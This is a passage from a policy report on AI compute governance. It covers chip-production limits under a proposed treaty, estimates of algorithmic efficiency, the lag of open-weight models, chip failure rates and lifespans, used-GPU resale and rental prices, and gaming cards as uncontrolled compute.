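A limit on production falls in between. Scher and colleagues would stop production only at facilities where inspectors can't track the chips, and would let the treaty's council cap world output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion. If factories only replaced failed chips, dilution would continue as fast as chips failed. With 10 percent failing each year and 5 percent of the replacements escaping control, the uncontrolled share would take about seven years to fall from 100 percent to 50. If owners replaced a quarter of their chips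 each year, it would take less than three. Scher and colleagues say AI chips usually last only a few years, which would favour the faster figure.

They also consider banning the production of AI chips, in case monitoring the factories and preventing smuggling proved impossible. Destroying the existing chips as well would give the rest of the world far more warning if a country broke the treaty, since rebuilding the industry might take it a decade or more. They decide this isn't clearly worth losing the chips' benefits. But their treaty can't wait for new chips to outnumber old ones, so it would give governments 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a monitored facility.

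## Keeping a lead or denying a fixed capability

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so a single hidden cluster could defeat it. If US export controls only have to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, the task is easier, because a few thousand smuggled chips make little difference to that lead.

A frontier-relative goal is to keep a rival or an unlicensed developer behind the most capable systems of the day, as in the Chinese example. A fixed-capability goal is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, however far the frontier moves. For instance, a government might want nobody outside a few secure laboratories to have a model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Unless defenses had improved, that model would be just as dangerous ten years later, even if newer models were far more capable.

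Suppose the leading developer trains its best model on 300,000 H100s, while an outsider beyond the reach of controls has 10,000. Algorithms then improve until the same training takes a thirtieth of the computation. The outsider can now train that model, so a fixed-capability goal of denying it has failed. But the leader also has the better algorithms, and it still has 30 times as many chips. If it has increased its own stock tenfold in the meantime, its advantage has grown to 300-fold, and the outsider's 10,000 chips threaten the frontier-relative goal less than they did at the start.

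### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this process. A developer spends an amount of money i on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations b that buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms determines the performance p that those operations produce, so p = f_a(b). Put together, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, and each improvement has two effects:

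- The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, including for the developers with the largest budgets.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, who all want some "Capability X". The large investor gets X first. Further improvements bring it within reach of the company and eventually the individual, but by then the large investor has something better.

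Someone who relies on chips they already own benefits from better algorithms, but cheaper hardware (an improvement in f_h) helps them only if they can buy more chips.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same algorithms. In fact, the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and have become reluctant to publish their methods, and both changes widen their lead.

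A performance ceiling, by contrast, lets everyone else catch up with the leaders. Computers could already read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now helps very little with that task. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, the leaders eventually lose their advantage in it.

If the goal is to deny a fixed capability, the model implies that controls on training only delay its spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defenses during the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. Leading developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government. They could also use their stronger models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them with weaker models. To defend against engineered viruses,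 governments could require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders.

Defense may not always be possible. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly worse model. Pilz and colleagues therefore accept that governments may have to restrict the development of some abilities outright, but they doubt that the spread of those abilities can be fully controlled. If the leading developers paused, the access effect would continue, and more people would become able to build what the leaders had decided not to build.

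### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The length of the critical period depends largely on how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. Estimates of the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls each year range from less than 2 to about 60.

The best-known figure, 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which derived it from models published between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gets about 3, but from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The first figure is for training and the second for inference, so neither strongly confirms the other. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only about 1.6 for training when the data and the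 size of the model stay the same.

Aaron Scher, the first author of the treaty proposal, came to think that 3 times a year was much too low. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he compared the scores of models released from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he picked out every model that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the computation needed to reach that score fell. The median rate across the scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60.

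The higher figure depends heavily on one score, 45, where the fitted trend shows the required computation falling by a factor of about 30,000 a year. That trend covers only seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less. Without that score, the weighted average would be a factor of about 25 a year. At the highest score GPT-4 passed, which has 28 months of data, the required computation fell by a factor of about 9 a year.

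Scher doesn't treat 60 as his best guess either:

| Source | Yearly factor | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | – | Training, with fixed data and model size |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5–64 | Pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | – | Running open models |
| Scher, median | 16 | – | Reaching a benchmark score that another model has already reached |
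| Scher, weighted average | 57 | – | The same |
| Scher, overall view | 20 | 2–200 | The same |

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 paper, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and says his answer might vary from day to day.

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2024 figure leaves out the benefits of post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning through problems. Scher's scores include those benefits, as well as the benefit of letting a model think for longer before it answers, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Developers of recent models may also have tuned them to do well on the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

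Scher separately measures what he calls catch-up. Once somebody has built a strong model, others can train smaller ones on its answers, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't directly help anyone surpass it.

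Catch-up is the right measure for most fixed-capability goals because the worry is that others will reproduce an ability the leaders have already demonstrated, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously. But the catch-up rate may be lower for a hidden developer without access to the strongest models, and lower still if a treaty has prevented anyone from building a model worth copying.

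### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, about 50 times as much as the estimate for GPT-4. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.4 × 10^21 in 100 days. The training run therefore needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, roughly the whole of Colossus 1. The table shows how many it would need later:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
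|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 97,000 | 32,000 | 10,800 |
| 10 times | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 20 times | 15,000 | 730 | 37 |
| 60 times | 4,900 | 81 | 1 or 2 |

If the compute needed for the run falls by a factor of 3 each year, the run still needs a large data center after three years, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the run fits after three years on a cluster well below the 750-H100 threshold in the US rule on remote access. At a factor of 60, the run would fit on 16 H100s in less than two and a half years, and a treaty that ignored clusters of that size would no longer prevent it, however small the uncontrolled share had become.

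The bottom row is unrealistic as a forecast. It assumes a 60-fold improvement every year for three years, or 216,000-fold in total, but Scher offered even his lower estimate of 20-fold only for the following year. At 60-fold a year, one H100 could train a model equal to GPT-4 in less than four days by 2026. The rate of about 9-fold a year that Scher found at GPT-4's level is more believable. Over 28 months, that rate gives a 150-fold reduction, which cuts the hardware needed to train such a model in eleven weeks from 10,000 H100s to fewer than 70.

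Even a tenfold gain each year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. Ho points out that this rate would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have quite similar designs. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. If so, a hidden developer needs the data as well as the chips.

### The case that small developers catch up

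The performance effect should protect the goal of keeping a lead, because the leaders benefit from every improvement too. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT argue that this protection won't last (summarized in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). They compare two developers who start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader's budget grows 3.6-fold every year, while the "meek" developer's stays at $1,000. The leader pulls ahead at first, but later the gap shrinks.

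Training computation has diminishing returns. Developers measure training by its loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. The avoidable part is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms, and α is a small positive number.

As an illustration, take α = 0.15, near the top of the range in recent scaling studies. Let algorithmic efficiency double every eight months and hardware price performance every two years, so that a fixed budget buys about 4 times as much effective computation each year. The leader then gains 4 × 3.6, or about 14 times a year. With the avoidable loss set to 1 at the start:

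| Years | Leader's avoidable loss | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 6.8 |

The difference in loss grows and then shrinks, as the MIT researchers say, but the ratio keeps growing. After ten years, the meek developer's model makes nearly seven times as much avoidable error. Small developers eventually catch up if what people can do with a model depends on the difference in loss, but never if it depends on the ratio.

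For ordinary uses, such as answering customers' questions, the difference is probably the better guide, since most tasks have a point beyond which extra accuracy is worthless. But the researchers accept that a small advantage can decide a contest, and that a leader whose computation keeps growing exponentially might keep pulling away from its opponents. They are also unsure whether their model holds when developers train on synthetic data, which could teach AI systems skills that no human has. Military and intelligence competition looks much more like a contest than an ordinary use, so the meek models argument is weakest in the areas where governments care most about staying ahead.

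A small developer that spends its $1,000 on better hardware each time is in a better position than the owner of a fixed set of old chips, who gains only from better algorithms.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the same MIT researchers found evidence that points the other way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), they trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and of the LSTM, the design it replaced. They measured how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less than the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one, which took more computation to reach.

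Extending those trends to the size of notable training runs in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. A very small run of 10^16 FLOP would have become only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years.

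The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Modest errors in the slopes could greatly change the totals. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also found that some techniques made small models worse and began to help only as the models grew.

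If this pattern continues, it favors whoever has the most chips, which helps a frontier-relative goal. It also affects a fixed-capability goal. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single invention can look like steady progress if developers keep using it in larger and larger runs, where its advantage is greater. Part of the historical rate of 3 times a year may have come from this effect. But the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability falls when somebody finds a better method or better data, not when a company builds a bigger data center.

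The example above may therefore overstate the danger when it uses a rate based on the progress of ever larger models. Scher's estimates avoid this problem because he held the benchmark score constant and looked at how little computation was needed to reach it. His figures have other weaknesses, but they measure what matters when the goal is to deny a fixed capability.

Small developers don't depend entirely on the leaders' scale, either. Sanderson and colleagues combined several techniques that work at any size and measured a gain of up to 3.5 times in small models. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't stop it. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained with about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million, on better chips, for a model that was no better. But 2.8 million chip-hours is about 1,160 chips running for 100 days,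 so an amateur could not have repeated it.

Limits on computing power might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers may not recognize a method that works only at large scale until they have tried it at large scale. A treaty that prevented large runs would then delay some of the discoveries that make small runs dangerous.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that people have to train a dangerous model themselves, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model once its developer publishes it. Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting spread of its abilities as immediate and irreversible. Someone who steals a model's weights can also use its abilities without training it.

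Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI first found an average lag of three months on its general AI capability index, and then four months for January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The lag is probably longer for some of the abilities that worry governments. Barry compared models on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on these tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, although some of the difference could come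 from outside companies running the open models badly.

Even a lag of a year would be short compared with the wait for better algorithms. In the worked example, someone with 290 H100s would have to wait more than six years to train the dangerous model if efficiency improved threefold a year, and three years if it improved tenfold. If a developer published a comparable model six months after the leaders built theirs, those 290 chips would be more than enough to run it. If the goal is to deny a fixed capability, one well-equipped company's decision to publish can therefore matter more than all the chips in private hands.

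It also shortens the critical period. Software companies may be able to find and fix many of their worst vulnerabilities in six or seven months with the help of a stronger model, but dozens of countries are unlikely to pass laws on DNA screening that quickly. Work on those laws would have to start before anyone had shown that a model could do the harm they are meant to prevent.

Chip controls can still lengthen the lag, since somebody has to train an open-weight model before publishing it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow from between three and six months to about nine, because the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to distill. Nine months is an estimate, but a longer lag would serve both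 goals by keeping Chinese developers further behind and giving everyone more time to prepare.

Once a model's weights are public, controls on chips can limit only how many copies somebody runs and how fast they run. Those limits would hamper a hacking campaign that needed thousands of copies working at once, but would hardly matter to a person who needed one copy to answer questions about a virus.

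## How long data-center chips last and who buys them used

Someone with a few hundred uncontrolled chips and a downloaded model can keep running the model until the chips fail. Estimates of how long that takes vary widely, partly because "lifetime" can mean three things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks permanently. Its economic life ends when the power and space it uses are worth more than its output. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost.

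How long chips physically last matters most for control over supply. A cloud company may replace a working chip after four years because a newer one would earn more, but an owner who can't buy newer chips has good reason to keep the old ones running.

### How often chips fail

*Lifespan of AI Chips*, an article from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, gives a useful life of one to three years, which is among the shortest estimates. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips would last three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced that remark to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote an interview service that pays industry insiders by the hour, giving them an incentive to sound certain.

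Failure counts are available for several large fleets. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistics paper, analyzes records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites figures from IBM, and Epoch AI calculated a failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model.

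| Fleet | Period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs | Nearly 7 years | GPUs with at least one serious error of two kinds | 4,220, or 22 percent |
| Llama 3.1 training, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | GPU-related failures | 268, or about 11 a year per 100 chips |
| Second-hand cluster, 128 V100s | 1 year | GPUs that needed replacing | 1 |
| IBM's AI clusters | Not given | Hardware failures of all kinds | 2–5 percent a month |

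Most of these failures didn't destroy a chip. The V100 cluster had 58 incidents, and its operators fixed 50 of them by restarting software or rebooting a machine. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. *DumpsterCluster* reports an annual device failure rate of 6.25 percent, but that figure divides all eight failed parts by 128 GPUs. For the GPUs alone, the rate was under 1 percent.

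Newer chips also recover from many faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois for two and a half years. The most fragile component was a small processor that manages the rest of the GPU, and its errors usually required a reboot. One reboot took 23 hours, including the wait for other jobs on the machine to finish. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the hardware, partly because these GPUs can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one. On average, the machines were available 99.5 percent of the time.

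SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9 percent, from Meta's Llama study. It separately quotes an analyst who says chips run so hot that some burn out. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, attributes the 9 percent to 148 GPU failures, but that would be about 6 percent a year. Epoch AI counts more failures and gets 11 percent. The rate depends on which faults count as GPU failures, and Epoch AI notes that many of the faults may not have been permanent.

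The Titan supercomputer provides the best evidence on ageing because it ran for so long. Its GPUs sat in three stacked cages cooled by air blown in from below. In the coolest cage, according to Goedecke, more than 95 percent survived for three years. After six years, survival in that cage ranged from over 90 percent in the best positions to a little over 60 percent in the worst. An uncontrolled owner with poor cooling would probably lose chips faster than a cloud company does.

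Titan's record is less reassuring than those figures suggest. The full records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, but the machine held only 18,688 at a time, so its operators must have installed many replacements. Epoch AI cites an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU, which isn't the same as a lifespan because a GPU can recover from a failure.

It seems plausible that between 1 and 10 percent of chips fail permanently each year, though the newest and hottest chips don't have a long record yet. Half of an uncontrolled stock would still work after 13 years at a 5 percent annual loss, or after six and a half years at 10 percent. This assumes that old chips fail no more often than young ones, which is probably too optimistic for the later years.

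A lower failure rate also means that the leak rate must be lower for a fully uncontrolled stock to start shrinking. If 5 percent of chips fail each year instead of the 10 percent assumed earlier, the leak rate must be below about 2 percent rather than about 4 percent.

Failures have much less effect on world totals. When Epoch AI estimated the installed computing power of Nvidia chips through 2024, it assumed an average life of five years and then tried three and nine. Growth was 2.3 times a year in every case. The estimated total was about 4 × 10^21 operations per second with a five-year life, 3 × 10^21 with three years, and hardly different with nine. Working chips from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, had slightly more computing power at the end of 2024 than two years earlier, but newer chips had added so much that Ampere's share of the total fell from 87 percent to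 21 percent.

### When a working chip stops being worth running

Goedecke reports that a B100, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A data center with enough power for 1,000 A100s could run 500 B100s, which would do the work of 2,500 A100s. If power is scarce, the owner has a strong reason to remove the A100s. If power is available but new chips are hard to get, running both makes more sense.

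The most demanding work moves to new hardware within a few years. Epoch AI measured how long after release developers kept using each chip design to train models that were among the ten largest at publication. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. After that, owners typically use the chips to run finished models, first for customers who want immediate answers and later for jobs that can wait.

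Chips can remain in commercial service much longer. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip's launch, and it kept some earlier Nvidia designs for seven to nine years, according to Philpot. These figures measure how long a design stayed in use, so many of the individual chips were younger. Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026, nearly six years after the A100 first shipped, that the company had never retired an A100 server.

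Better software can also make old chips more useful. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. An uncontrolled owner can benefit too, if it can get the software.

Companies' depreciation schedules are a poor guide to how long chips last. Amazon extended its schedule for servers from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 all three of the biggest cloud companies used six, according to SiliconANGLE. In early 2025, Amazon shortened the schedule for some servers to five years because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta, which was buying much the same technology, lengthened its own to five and a half.

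Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argues that such depreciation schedules make profits look too high. A $25,000 chip adds about $4,200 a year to its owner's reported expenses if the cost is spread over six years, but about $8,300 if it is spread over three. Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate these expenses by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, their shareholders have a problem, but the accounting doesn't change how long the chips work.

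### From first owner to scrap

An owner that no longer needs a chip for training usually has other work for it, or can rent it to customers. Owners that do sell often use a specialist in disposing of computer equipment, who tests the hardware, erases stored data and finds a buyer. Refurbishers replace bad parts and may add a warranty. Philpot says this raises the price of an H100 by 15 to 25 percentage points compared with a used one sold as is. Dealers can strip unwanted servers for parts or send them to recyclers.

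The usual buyers of used chips are smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses that can't afford new chips or don't want to wait for them. Philpot also lists companies in regions with limited access to new GPUs. That group could include buyers who are short of chips because of export controls.

The resale market can include recent chips, some of them among the best available. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips began to reach it in early 2026, mostly from cancelled orders and short leases.

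Most published prices come from companies with an interest in the market. Philpot is marketing director of Luxor Technology, which serves Bitcoin miners, some of whom have GPUs to sell. Barkr values GPUs for lenders who accept them as collateral. Their figures for early 2026 are best read as asking prices, even where Barkr calls them the going rate. Philpot acknowledges that private deals can be much cheaper.

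| Used hardware | Price per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | about $7,800 | Philpot |
| A100, 80 GB | about $18,900 | Philpot |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr |
| A100, on an eight-GPU board listed on eBay | about $1,800 | Philpot |
| H100 | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr |
| H100, in an eight-GPU server | about $19,000–22,500 | Philpot |

The prices are not very consistent. Barkr's H100 costs more than Philpot's, although Philpot's comes with its share of a complete server. It also costs at least as much as the average new H100, which Epoch AI puts at about $25,000, based on figures from Nvidia's chief executive. The A100s on eBay, however, cost about 85 percent less than Epoch AI's estimate of $10,000 to $15,000 for a new one in 2022 and 2023. That is close to the analyst's claim in SpaceDaily that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their value within three or four years.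 One listing is weak evidence, especially for a board that needs a server built around it, but it suggests that dealers' list prices may be much higher than what a desperate seller would accept.

Sales volumes are even less certain. The trading company Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s, on July 17, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with a supplier and helps with shipping. It says requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. These are the company's own figures, and they measure requests rather than completed sales.

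Epoch AI instead gives a rough upper limit on the share of computing power in chips old enough for resale. If owners keep chips for an average of three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, these older chips make up less than 1/2.3^3, or about a twelfth, of the total. Based on the sales records used earlier, their share was only 1.4 percent at the end of 2025, and many of them were still with their first owners.

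According to the same records, the computing capacity turning three years old will rise from about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 5 million in 2027 and 13 million in 2028.

### The collapse in rents that reversed

In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that the resale market couldn't absorb so much hardware. Potential buyers had far less money than the companies buying new chips, and Nvidia was releasing a better generation every 12 to 18 months, before buyers could absorb the previous one. Rents seemed to confirm this. An H100 had once rented for more than $8 an hour, but the market tracker Silicon Data now put it at $2.10, and an A100 at $1.35. Princeton CITP concluded that these rents covered running costs plus a small margin, so owners were in effect charging nothing for the hardware itself.

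The article doesn't break down running costs, and electricity alone can't explain the claim. Sastry and colleagues used a figure of about 1.25 kilowatts for an H100 in a cluster, not counting cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 13 cents an hour. A rent of $2.10 an hour leaves nearly $2 for cooling, space, staff and networking.

Rents then rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August by Silicon Data's figures, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report. For September, the trading platform Ornn recorded a 22 percent rise in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows how much reported rents depend on the method used to measure them.

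| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about $8 | Peak, according to Barkr |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data |
| August 2026 | nearly $3 | Silicon Data |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rates |

Rent for the A100 also rose, six years after its release. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found rents for every GPU it tracked were at least 9 percent higher than a steady six-year decline in value would imply. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the direction matches the other measures. Rents in October were still far below the 2024 peak, so the Princeton article was right that they had fallen a long way, but it wrongly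 expected new chips to keep pushing them down.

The most likely explanation is that chip factories couldn't keep up with demand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that power was the usual limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, but that chip supply became the tighter limit in 2026. TSMC takes two to four years to build a new factory, and a shortage of memory chips tightened supply further. Companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips rented H100s instead.

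Barkr disagrees about the cause and says the main shortage is still power. A power shortage frees used chips for sale because the owner of a connected site gains by replacing old chips with better ones, whereas an owner facing a chip shortage keeps the old chips alongside the new.

Owners have kept their chips. Meta extended the planned life of some older data centers because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough, according to CNAS. An H100 rented at $3 an hour for 70 percent of the year brings in about $18,000 before running costs, so an owner who could sell it for $25,000 would collect more than that in rent in less than a year and a half. High rents therefore raise the resale price while reducing the number of chips resold.

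Scarcity helps governments control supply by keeping most old chips with large companies they already know about, but it also makes each chip that comes up for sale more profitable to smuggle. Alpine Macro, cited by Ma, expects a black market to keep supplying Chinese buyers because their demand far exceeds the legal supply.

Scarcity has delayed sales of used chips, but a slump in AI spending could put many fairly new ones on the market at once. Several smaller cloud companies have borrowed against their chips, including CoreWeave, which raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with H100s as security. If such a company defaulted, its lenders would want to sell the hardware.

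### Former cryptocurrency-mining hardware

An earlier slump shows how this can happen. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining in September 2022. Until then, miners earned coins by running graphics cards day and night to solve a computational puzzle. Together they made about 900 trillion attempts per second, equivalent to about 15 million popular gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3070, which could each make about 60 million. The real number of cards is uncertain because miners used many kinds of hardware, and some miners switched to smaller cryptocurrencies instead of selling their cards.

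Most of those cards were poorly suited to large AI models. Ethereum mining needed fast memory but only about 5 gigabytes of it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so an 8-gigabyte card can run only much smaller models by itself. Cards with the most memory, such as the 24-gigabyte RTX 3090, were the most useful for AI. Mining cards also hardly needed to exchange data, so miners often connected each one through a single slow link. A buyer who wants to split one model across several cards needs to put them in a different machine.

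Nvidia also sold cards just for mining, with no output for a screen. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as the A100, but Nvidia gave it only 8 gigabytes of memory and a very slow connection to the rest of the computer, and limited some of its arithmetic. These cards can run small models, but even a large number of them can't replace a cluster of A100s. Bitcoin machines are useless for AI because their chips can do only one calculation.

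Years of mining don't seem to have worn out the cards. Goedecke mentions that many old ones still work, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

Mining companies have contributed more to AI through their sites than through their old cards. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner, then bought large numbers of new data-center GPUs and rented them out. Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific and IREN have converted some of their sites to AI. These sites already had grid connections, which new data centers in the most crowded markets can wait five to seven years to get, according to Barkr. The miners still had to install better cooling and much faster networks. Some also bought data-center GPUs, and Philpot expects those who leave the business to sell them.

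### What resale does to control

A company that reuses its chips internally or rents them out still owns them, so a government that could give that company orders before still can. A sale, by contrast, gives the chip a new owner. US export rules cover used chips as well as new ones, so a broker who ships a used chip abroad needs a licence wherever the original seller would have needed one. But a sale between two American companies needs no export licence, so it leaves no licensing record of where the chip went.

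Some private records usually remain after a chip is resold. Nvidia or the server maker knows the first customer, each dealer has invoices, and a warranty may link a serial number to a later owner. A lender that accepted the chip as collateral also has a reason to track it. But different companies hold these records, so an investigator would have to connect them one sale at a time, and the records can stop at a private cash sale. Certificates that a dealer erased a server's data protect the previous owner's secrets, but they don't show who is using the server now.

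Brokers could still be a good place to enforce controls because the most useful secondhand hardware tends to pass through them in bulk. Barkr's early data suggest that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards. These servers come with eight chips already connected by fast links, which makes them more valuable for AI and easier for a dealer to notice.

Buyers also need somewhere to run the chips. Barkr says modern AI racks need 50 to 120 kilowatts each, and it values a server in a working data center above the same server in a warehouse. Princeton CITP points out that most organizations with enough power, cooling and skilled staff are already in the business, so buyers and sellers are largely the same companies. Used servers may also need new memory and storage, and some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025.

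These needs limit large buyers much more than small ones. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need more than 12 megawatts before cooling, but 16 need only 20 kilowatts, which a small commercial building could supply. The builders of the second-hand V100 cluster ran a model with 70 billion weights on GPUs that cost about $60 each. *DumpsterCluster* warns that such hardware takes more work to monitor and repair, but a determined group could manage that.

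Suppose, for illustration, that owners sell 10 percent of the chips that turn three in 2028, and that 5 percent of those sold end up with uncontrolled buyers. About 65,000 H100-equivalents would then escape control that year, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. That would be a tiny share of the world's computing power by 2028, but a single buyer who could collect all of it and find the electricity to run it would have more than six times the hardware in the GPT-4 example.

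## Gaming and workstation graphics cards

Gaming graphics cards are sold directly to private buyers, whereas used data-center chips reach them through brokers. The industry ships more than 10 million gaming cards a quarter, most buyers need no licence, and hardly anyone records where the cards end up. Workstation cards, made for engineers and film studios, use largely the same chips with more memory. Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100-equivalents does not include any of these cards.

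### How much computing power the cards hold

Figures from Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, add up to about 115 million desktop graphics cards shipped from the start of 2024 through the third quarter of 2026. About 35 million of these shipped in 2024. TechPowerUp reported 8.7 million, 9.5 million and 8.1 million for the first three quarters of that year, and a growth rate in PC Gamer implies about 8.4 million for the fourth. Shipments rose to 44.8 million in 2025, according to IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's data. The first half of 2026 added 24.3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026), and the third quarter added 11.2 million.

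The number of older cards still working is much less certain. Peddie forecasts in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 193 million cards will be in use by 2030, but in late 2024 his firm forecast only 119 million for 2028. The middle estimate below assumes that 60 million older cards still work.

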